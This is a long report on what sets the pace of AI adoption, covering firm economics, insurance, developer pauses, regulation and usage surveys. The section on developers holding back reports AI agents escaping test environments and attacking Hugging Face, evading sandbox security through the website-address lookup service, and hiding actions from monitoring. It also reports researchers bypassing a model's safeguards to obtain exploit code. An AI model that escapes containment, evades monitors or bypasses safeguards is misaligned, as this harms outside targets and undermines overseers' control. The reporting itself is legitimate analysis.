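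As with the Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco's power cut, the danger came from many machines responding in the same way at once. A slower rollout would have delayed the danger by a few years. The remedy was to change the settings on roughly 300,000 existing systems, and the 2012 law shared the cost among electricity consumers.

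## How markets set the speed of AI use

Competition pushes firms to adopt AI quickly, but a firm can also gain by waiting, because next year's models may be much better and a system built around this year's models may not be able to use them.

### The option to wait

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices for a firm: installing an AI system now, running a small pilot, or waiting a year. In the paper's model, a system's yearly earnings equal the firm's skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the available AI models.

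Take a firm with a skill of 0.8 when model quality is 1, so that a system would earn $0.8 million this year. Installing it costs $2 million. Next year quality will be either 1.4 or 2.2, with equal chances, and the firm counts next year's money at 95% of its value. If it installs the system now, practice will raise its skill to 1, but the system depends so heavily on the current model that it captures only a fifth of the improvement, which averages 0.8. In millions of dollars, the firm can expect

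−2 + 0.8 + 0.95 × 1 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = −0.098

If the firm waits, its skill stays at 0.8. Even the better models would earn it only 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76, less than the cost of installation, so it would never install the system and would neither gain nor lose. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing itself, but it raises the firm's skill to 1.2. With the better models, a full system would then earn 2.64, or 0.64 more than it costs. With the weaker ones it would earn 1.68, and the firm would drop the project. The pilot is worth

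−0.12 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.184

Tewari's own example has the same average quality but a continuous range of outcomes, and the choices rank in the same order, with values of 0.117 for the pilot, 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for installing now. Faster progress can delay full adoption by raising the pilot's value more than the value of installing now. If the firm expects an average quality of 2.4 next year instead of 1.8, the pilot's value rises to 0.726, while the value of installing now rises only to 0.016.

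Competition can outweigh the benefit of waiting. If holding back would cost the firm in the simplified example more than $282,000 in lost business, it should install the system now, even though it expects the system to lose money. Flexibility also encourages earlier adoption. A system that could capture four-fifths of the improvement would be worth 0.358 if installed immediately, more than the pilot. Standards that make it easy to switch models would therefore speed up adoption and also help a firm abandon a model that turned out to be harmful.

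Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, and he chose his numbers for illustration. In his model, a late adopter also has only one year to recover the full cost of installation, which understates the value of waiting. The most relevant evidence he cites is from Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a popular assistant launched in late 2022. That fits the theory, but it concerns investment in general rather than AI projects.

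### More code than finished software

Firms that adopt AI may gain much less from it than their level of use suggests. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately.

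Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the 30% leaves out agents that work alone, which cannot release software directly. It is therefore fairer to compare the 30% with the 140% increase in commits than with the 180%, which slightly exaggerates the gap.

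Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for people to review, test and launch what the tools produce. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so neither can easily replace the other. Suppose code and review contribute equally to one stage of production. With that elasticity, doubling the code without adding review would raise output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

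Users have not taken up the extra software either. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and more mildly on Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces studied. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people need longer to find them. They also can't see most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the gains might be larger.

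### Whether organisations will stay the bottleneck

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply the same argument well beyond software. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

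Suppose, for example, that a new drug takes 12 years, three to find the compound and nine to test it. An AI system that found the compound overnight would still leave nine years of testing. For Kapoor and colleagues, the work is then to find out whether testing itself can safely go faster. They accept that slowing change can gain time, but they object to people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want to preserve them for their own sake.

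Others argue that sufficiently capable AI will remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, who predict a century's progress within a few years, and to some of the industry's fiercest critics. A more modest version is that agents will take over the reviewing, testing and paperwork that now cause delays. New companies could also build their procedures around agents from the start and take business from firms that are slow to reorganise.

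The GitHub data offer a partial test, because they cover successive generations of tools. Line-completion tools raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. If the effects multiply, the agents that work alongside developers raised commits by a further 75% or so, and releases by 20%. In both cases releases rose roughly a quarter as much as commits, so the bottleneck was about as tight with the newer tools as with the older ones. That supports Kapoor and colleagues for the period up to early 2026. It is weaker evidence about agents that can review code as well as write it, and Demirer himself expects better AI to ease some of the constraints.

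Kapoor and colleagues also point to a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and its results on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote. If agents begin to pass such tests, the organisational lag should shorten first in work that needs no one else's permission, but a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years will not get shorter.

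### Insurance and lawsuits

Many insurers are now refusing to cover AI at all instead of charging more for risky uses. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms most American insurers rely on, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses' definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for its management and professional liability policies. According to Rough Notes, it even applies to a company's failure to detect AI content made by someone else.

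American states review insurers' policy wording, so public bodies helped limit AI coverage. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damages, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Seven insurers account for over 60% of such filings in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, so a few companies and one shared set of forms could change the terms for much of the economy. But Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, argues that cyber or property insurance may still cover some AI losses, such as those from a failed logistics system.

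Excluding AI from an insurance policy is a less precise way to slow its use than charging for the risk. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets uses an AI tool that has a 1% chance each year of doing $20 million of damage to other people, an expected $200,000 a year. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least that much, and the firm would probably give up the tool. Under an old policy that ignored AI, the firm would pay nothing extra. If the policy excluded AI, the firm would risk only its own $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and might well keep using the tool. Under the same exclusion, a company with $10 billion in assets would face the full expected loss of $200,000 a year.

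Exclusions therefore slow wealthy and careful firms more than small, reckless ones, unless customers insist on proof of insurance. Start-ups have begun to sell separate AI cover, which could let firms pay for protection that other insurers refuse to offer. The start-ups will need loss records to set premiums well, and insurers are leaving the market partly because they can't yet price the risk. This doesn't show that exclusions have reduced AI use so far.

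Lawsuits have mostly concerned how companies build AI. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American cases challenging the use of copyrighted works in training, and he represents the plaintiffs in eight of them. Large awards would raise the price of AI for all users, whether or not their use is dangerous. Such awards became less likely in September 2026, when the US government told a court that it considers this kind of training fair use.

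### Money and power

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. Nervous investors demand a higher return, which matters most for investments that take decades to pay for themselves. If the return they want rises from 8% to 12%, chips that cost $10 billion and last five years would have to earn about $2.8 billion a year instead of $2.5 billion, an increase of 11%. A power station that costs the same and lasts 30 years would have to earn $1.24 billion a year instead of $0.89 billion, an increase of 40%. Expensive finance could therefore prolong a shortage of electricity more than a shortage of chips.

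Slowing AI use would take a while, because existing data centres can keep running. If companies had built too many, they might cut prices to fill them, and use would speed up while investment fell.

A lack of grid connections for data centres limits AI use more directly, and local opposition can also stop data centres from being built. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times poll in which 61% of likely voters opposed building them. But a shortage of computing power rations AI only by price, so a fraudster who earns more per query than a school can outbid the school. If engineers halve the electricity needed for each query, the same grid connection will serve twice as many queries from both.

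### When developers hold back

Developers can slow AI use by delaying or restricting a release, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos from most customers for about four months. OpenAI delayed or restricted releases four times between July and September 2026.

| When | What OpenAI did | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Paused training | Its agents escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face | Two weeks |
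| Early August | Paused some work on Astra, then unreleased | It could not rule out "critical" hacking skills | Unclear |
| Late September | Paused training of its most capable models | An agent in a closed test reached a public chatbot | Until 1 October |
| 28 September | Held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised security concerns | Open-ended |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the first two events as the company's reasons for slowing down. OpenAI published it on 18 August, after the first pause had ended. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) presented the pause as new, although OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) had reported the Astra slowdown on 7 August.

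The first pause did not solve the problem. OpenAI announced better security for its test environments on 18 August, but on 20 September an agent got round it by sending queries through the service that looks up website addresses. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company would resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further attacks on its own system. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out, and they found several unknown flaws. This was a better use of the time than waiting, since the company learned about the danger without exposing anyone outside to it.

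But OpenAI set the condition and decided when it had met it. Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the company announced the pause, and the public found out only on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The outside groups METR and Redwood Research had tested the company's internal monitoring earlier in the year and found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had since patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this. Outsiders can sometimes see what escaped agents do on the open internet, as the research firm Transluce did in September, but they can't see whether a training run has stopped.

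The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra was different because it kept a product from customers. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model was more persistent in finishing tasks, which made it more useful but also raised the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company has not published a measurement that would let anyone else apply that standard.

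Competition probably keeps such delays short. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that his company would act alone in the meantime. The two training pauses delayed the company by a few weeks at most, and they did little to slow the use of AI because customers didn't yet have the affected models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to pause again.

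### Harms that carry a price

Markets respond best to harm that falls on a paying customer or on someone with the means to sue. A bank will drop a chatbot that misquotes its interest rates, and copyright owners can sue over the use of their work in training. Hugging Face could identify its attacker, and the publicity contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow down.

Private adoption of AI can be too fast because firms have little reason to slow down for harms they are unlikely to be held liable for. A worker whose job disappears usually has no claim against the firm that automated it, and nobody can sue over a school year in which pupils learned less. Someone defrauded with the help of AI may never find out which model the fraudster used. Firms also set aside too little for a disaster whose damages would exceed everything they own.

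Slow adoption by organisations can delay many of AI's benefits but only some of its dangers. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, while a criminal can direct an AI agent to attack the hospital's network without anyone's approval.

Most of these market limits on AI use also weaken as AI improves. The firm in Tewari's example installs its system once the models are good enough, and investors return when profits recover. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, however, a more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful, so the case for caution can be strongest when buyers and investors are most eager to proceed.

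## What regulators have done to the speed of AI use

Governments have blocked AI services, required companies to register them and set dates for new legal duties, but they have rarely measured whether people then adopted AI more slowly. A legal duty may take effect years after it is announced, and it may change little about what people do. Italy is the clearest test because its regulator cut off a popular service almost overnight, while neighbouring countries did not.

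### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it used to train ChatGPT. Users in Italy lost access the next day. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 Italian programmers on GitHub with 6,400 in Austria and France. They subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy to remove anything that affected all three countries, such as the approach of Easter. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a software release fell by about 50% for two working days, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from the usual level of about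 2.4%.

The result was fragile. Only about 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the 1.2-point fall means that about a dozen fewer of them published a release each day. Their other activity did not fall significantly, and neither did releases by Italians who listed no organisation.

The two economists later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. They found no significant overall effect on output, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners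 down with its mistakes, or simply distracting them.

Neither version measured how much Italians used ChatGPT, but the first looked for attempts to get round the block. It used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without the block. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale on the first working day, and 21 points higher on average over the week. The number of people using hard-to-detect connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 10%. Many employers forbid such tools, so the block probably worked better in offices than in homes. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models.

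Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than shares in less exposed ones. Losing one chatbot for a month can't explain a gap that large, because a share priced at 15 times yearly profit should lose only about 0.6% of its value if the company earns nothing for a month. Investors may have feared a longer or wider ban, or the estimate may reflect something other than the block.

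In 2025, 20% of Italians aged 16 to 74 used generative AI, compared with 33% across the EU, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Italy's block on ChatGPT is unlikely to be the cause, since use was even lower in Romania, which never blocked it.

Some AI products have also reached Europe late. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Meta's assistant arrived in the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch. Europeans could use ChatGPT in the meantime, so these delays may have done little to slow AI use overall.

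### China's register

Since August 2023, a company in China has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Companies that use such a system only internally don't have to register it. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months later. It took that long partly because the rules were not yet finished.

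The national internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 611 by the start of November 2025. The pace rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to about 31 a month in 2025. Applicants have typically had to allow several months, but the regulator does not publish waiting times or the number of companies that gave up, so the totals do not show how much registration delays a launch.

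A technical standard from February 2024 sets unusually exact thresholds for the assessment. Testers must check at least 1,000 answers and find at least 90% acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. These thresholds mostly concern what a model may write, including about politics. They help determine whether a service may open, but they don't tie its permitted growth to what happens to its users afterwards.

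AI use in China has grown very quickly despite registration. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024 and 515 million six months later. The popularity of DeepSeek, a Chinese model released in January 2025, probably explains much of the increase. Use might have grown even faster without the register, but China has no unregulated region to compare with.

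### Cleared devices that few doctors use

In the United States, the FDA reviews medical AI one device at a time. Most companies get clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

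Clearance has not led to wide use of most AI medical devices. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched billions of claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for procedures that use AI. Only two had more than 10,000 claims each: 67,306 for an assessment of coronary artery disease and 15,097 for a test for diabetic eye disease. The count misses hospitals that use AI without billing for it separately, but the gap between devices authorised and devices in regular use is still large. The FDA authorised the first autonomous test for diabetic eye disease in April 2018, but doctors got a dedicated billing code for such tests only in 2021, so faster clearance would have made little difference to those who were waiting for a way to get paid.

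A significant change to a device's software after clearance normally needs a new submission, which could discourage the company from improving the device. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the risks. It can then release an update without a new submission if the update passes its tests and stays within the plan.

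Suppose a plan lets a company retrain software that finds strokes on brain scans, as long as the new version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a test set. If the test set has 300 stroke scans, a version that really finds only 88% of strokes would pass about one time in six. With 3,000, it would pass less than one time in 1,000. The FDA therefore has to settle the size of the test set as well as the threshold before it gives up reviewing the update.

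Such a plan is an adaptive rule for updates. It speeds up improvements when the evidence is good and stops them when it isn't, without a new decision by officials. But it doesn't limit how many hospitals install the device, and it can't cover a change nobody foresaw.

### Europe proposes a condition and adopts a date

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, phases in its rules. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The most demanding rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, its provider must manage its risks, document how it works and show that it complies. These duties can delay a launch and make it more expensive, but they don't cap use.

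A company can show compliance most easily by following harmonised standards, technical documents that translate the law into engineering requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable guide that its research service has since updated, the European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many member states were also late in choosing the authorities and inspectors who would apply the rules. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 even if these preparations were unfinished.

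In November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace that date with a condition. The duties would begin six or 12 months, depending on the type of system, after it confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were available. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives the dates by which the duties would start even without that confirmation. Texas had used the same design to free electricity retailers from price controls.

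| Rule | Original start | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
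| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and agreed a fixed timetable, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Supporters of fixed dates wanted companies to be able to plan. CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that companies would have faced a "moving target" under the Commission's version, because officials could have brought the deadlines forward.

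By dropping the condition, lawmakers gave up only the possibility of an earlier start, which already looked modest. If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 March 2027, the rules for hiring and credit would have started on 1 September, three months before the final date. A confirmation after 2 June would not have moved the start date. MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that the full standards might not be available before December 2026, and by October of that year the standards bodies had published just one.

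The condition was also a poor signal for pacing AI. It would have measured whether companies had the means to comply, which is a sensible basis for deciding when a compliance duty starts, but not whether high-risk systems were hurting anyone. The Commission itself would have judged when the condition was met. Companies help write the standards, so those that wanted more time could have delayed the work, although the final dates would have limited how much time they gained.

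The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to late standards and late national preparations. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* describes adoption before 2 August as a priority for both Parliament and the Council. The law took effect on 27 July, only six days before the duties would have begun (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*) and eight months after the Commission proposed it. The EU did adjust a fixed timeline to events, but it needed a new law to do so.

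Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later start doesn't change. Someone who supports those demands could be just as unhappy with the delay, because people will apply for jobs and loans for another 16 months without the promised protection. The same problem could also recur at the new dates if the remaining standards are late again.

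The delay may even lead some companies to launch sooner, because most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin in December 2027 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. German households had a similar reason to connect solar panels before a tariff cut.

Lawmakers used the same law to act quickly against one kind of harm. Apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images had spread widely, so lawmakers added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, a little over four months after the amending law. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Lawmakers responded to visible harm without a formal trigger, but they could do so this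 quickly only because they were already amending the Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. These powers are the closest the Act comes to letting regulators set the pace of adoption, but it lets officials decide how serious a risk must be before they act.

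Eurostat found that 8% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The prospect of the high-risk rules did not stop adoption. The rules do not apply yet, so whether they will slow adoption is unknown.

### Colorado's moving start date

Colorado passed a similar law in May 2024, covering AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, after failing to agree on changes that companies wanted, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027.

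Neither postponement followed a measurement of harm or benefit. A business deciding in 2025 whether to buy hiring software had to guess when the duties would start and what they would be. That uncertainty could make careful companies slower to adopt AI, or lead others to ignore the law until it was certain to apply. The original law's duties have had no direct effect on AI use in the two and a half years since the governor signed it, because they never came into force.

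### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government stopped the use of an AI model within hours. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its staff.

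CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the order did not cover Americans. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

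Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government had no power to withdraw.

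The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department had reviewed the national security concerns. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one, so some of the slowdown continued after the controls were lifted.

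If Anthropic's tests are right, the order was a false alarm, because the safeguards' failure gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Officials were also dealing with a three-day-old model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A short, reversible suspension can be reasonable while experts check a report like Amazon's, but this order is harder to defend because, by Anthropic's account, it came without details of the concern.

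Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process set out in statute. It has begun drafting a scale with other companies that would score such bypasses on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easily others could find them. The bypass Amazon found would score low on the first criterion. An authority could use such a scale as a trigger, as long as someone other than the affected company did the scoring.

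The order stopped all use of Fable 5 for almost three weeks. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 sooner, after the government approved it on 26 June. The order probably affected overall AI use much less, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and customers could switch to its competitors.

### Copies, borders and large markets

A government can suspend a service more easily than a model whose weights are public. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so companies elsewhere could host them and anyone with powerful enough computers could run a copy. A block most easily affects ordinary users, who rely on an app.

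Licences have a similar limit. In 2024 Meta published models that could interpret images, but its licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using them directly. A bank with a legal department would respect that restriction, but a hobbyist could download a copy from another site without much fear of being caught.

Companies can also threaten to leave. ComplexDiscovery reports that Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on revising the AI Act, presented simpler rules as a way to keep technology companies in Europe. How much moving helps a company depends on what the rule covers. A limit on training applies where the developer works, so the developer can avoid it by moving, as Uber did when it took its self-driving tests from California to Arizona. The AI Act, however, applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, so a French company that moved to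 Texas would still have to follow it to keep its European customers.

Regulators of large markets have a good deal of power because they control access to many customers. Suppose a developer earns €30 million a year in each of five countries, and complying with a rule would cost it €100 million a year. If only one country adopts the rule, the developer will leave that country. If all five adopt it and a single change to the product satisfies them all, the developer will comply, because leaving would cost it €150 million a year. It may then sell the changed product everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

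Italy alone got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within four weeks, but the changes cost the company little. A rule that made a company hold back its best model for a year would cost far more, and the company might choose to leave a medium-sized market instead. Threatening to cut off market access doesn't work against someone who uses a downloaded model for fraud, because he has no customers there to lose.

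## Signals of AI use and capability

An authority that wants to set the pace of AI adoption needs to know how much AI is already used and what the next models will make possible. Many organisations publish figures on both, mostly for investors, customers and economists. Their estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten.

### Counting businesses

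The US Census Bureau runs the most useful survey. Every two weeks it asks about 200,000 businesses, from a panel of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The results come out about 18 days after the period they cover. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every reading since November 2025, when 17.3% of employers used AI. The share had risen to 25.0% by the start of November 2026.

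Single readings fluctuate. The national figure fell by 1.4 points in early February and took a month to recover. Averaging six surveys covers the whole panel and smooths out these fluctuations, but it adds delay. In early October the average was 23.3%, while the latest reading was 24.6%.

The Bureau also keeps changing the question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then about AI in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. The two series don't overlap, so nobody can tell how much of that rise was real. Shortly before the change, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use declining among large firms. A regulator who concluded that adoption had peaked would have been wrong, since 40.7% of firms of that size reported using AI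 by October 2026.

The second change came from the president. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Since 19 October the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The national figure fell only slightly, from 24.6% to 24.2%. The health care figure fell by three points, but it had also fallen by three points in February, when the question stayed the same, so the new wording may not be the cause. The change seems to have done little harm so far, but a trigger based on this survey would depend on a question that a president can rewrite.

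The survey also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in six months, which provides a leading indicator that researchers can check. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that checked it. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that plans made in early 2025 were accurate too. All these forecasts covered periods of fairly steady growth, so they don't show whether businesses could foresee a sudden change.

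Eurostat surveys European firms about AI use only once a year. It published its 2025 figure of 20% that December, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), so an official who relied on it in autumn 2026 had no data from it on growth in 2026. Eurostat also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which the American survey includes.

Payment data arrive faster. Each month Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes the share of its customers that paid for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) put the October share at 56.8%, 11 days after the month ended. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis already republishes the data, but its *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates them by saying that more than half of all businesses paid for AI, when the data cover only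 Ramp's customers. Ramp has moved towards measuring how much firms spend because, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the share using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". At October's pace of one point a month, the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI would take more than three years to reach 100%.

Fast data can also change after publication. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that monthly AI spending per employee among the top 1% of spenders fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Ramp first put July's figure at about $7,400, then raised it to about $8,000 when late transactions came in. August's fall would have been under 3% against the first July figure. August's figure may rise in the same way, so a trigger tied to the newest month could be set off by missing transactions.

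Developers publish the largest usage figures but explain them the least. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet announced in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures can't be added together, because many people use both products and a monthly count includes people who try an app once. The companies also choose when to publish and what counts as a user.

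### Why the estimates differ

Three more surveys show how much measured AI adoption depends on the question asked. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figures with a survey of individual workers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, discusses a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. The Census figures below come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and the Ramp figure comes from the company's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026).

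| What counts as adoption | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function (Census) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp's customers paying for AI | March 2026 | 50.4% |
| Firms using AI, according to senior executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |
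| Organisations regularly using AI in at least one function (McKinsey) | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The second figure is higher than the first because large firms use AI more. The third is higher again, probably because some people use AI without their employer reporting it. Firms that reported using AI employ only 32% of workers, so if the two surveys cover similar workers, at least another 9% must be using it at other firms. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and McKinsey counts an organisation as an adopter if one department uses AI regularly.

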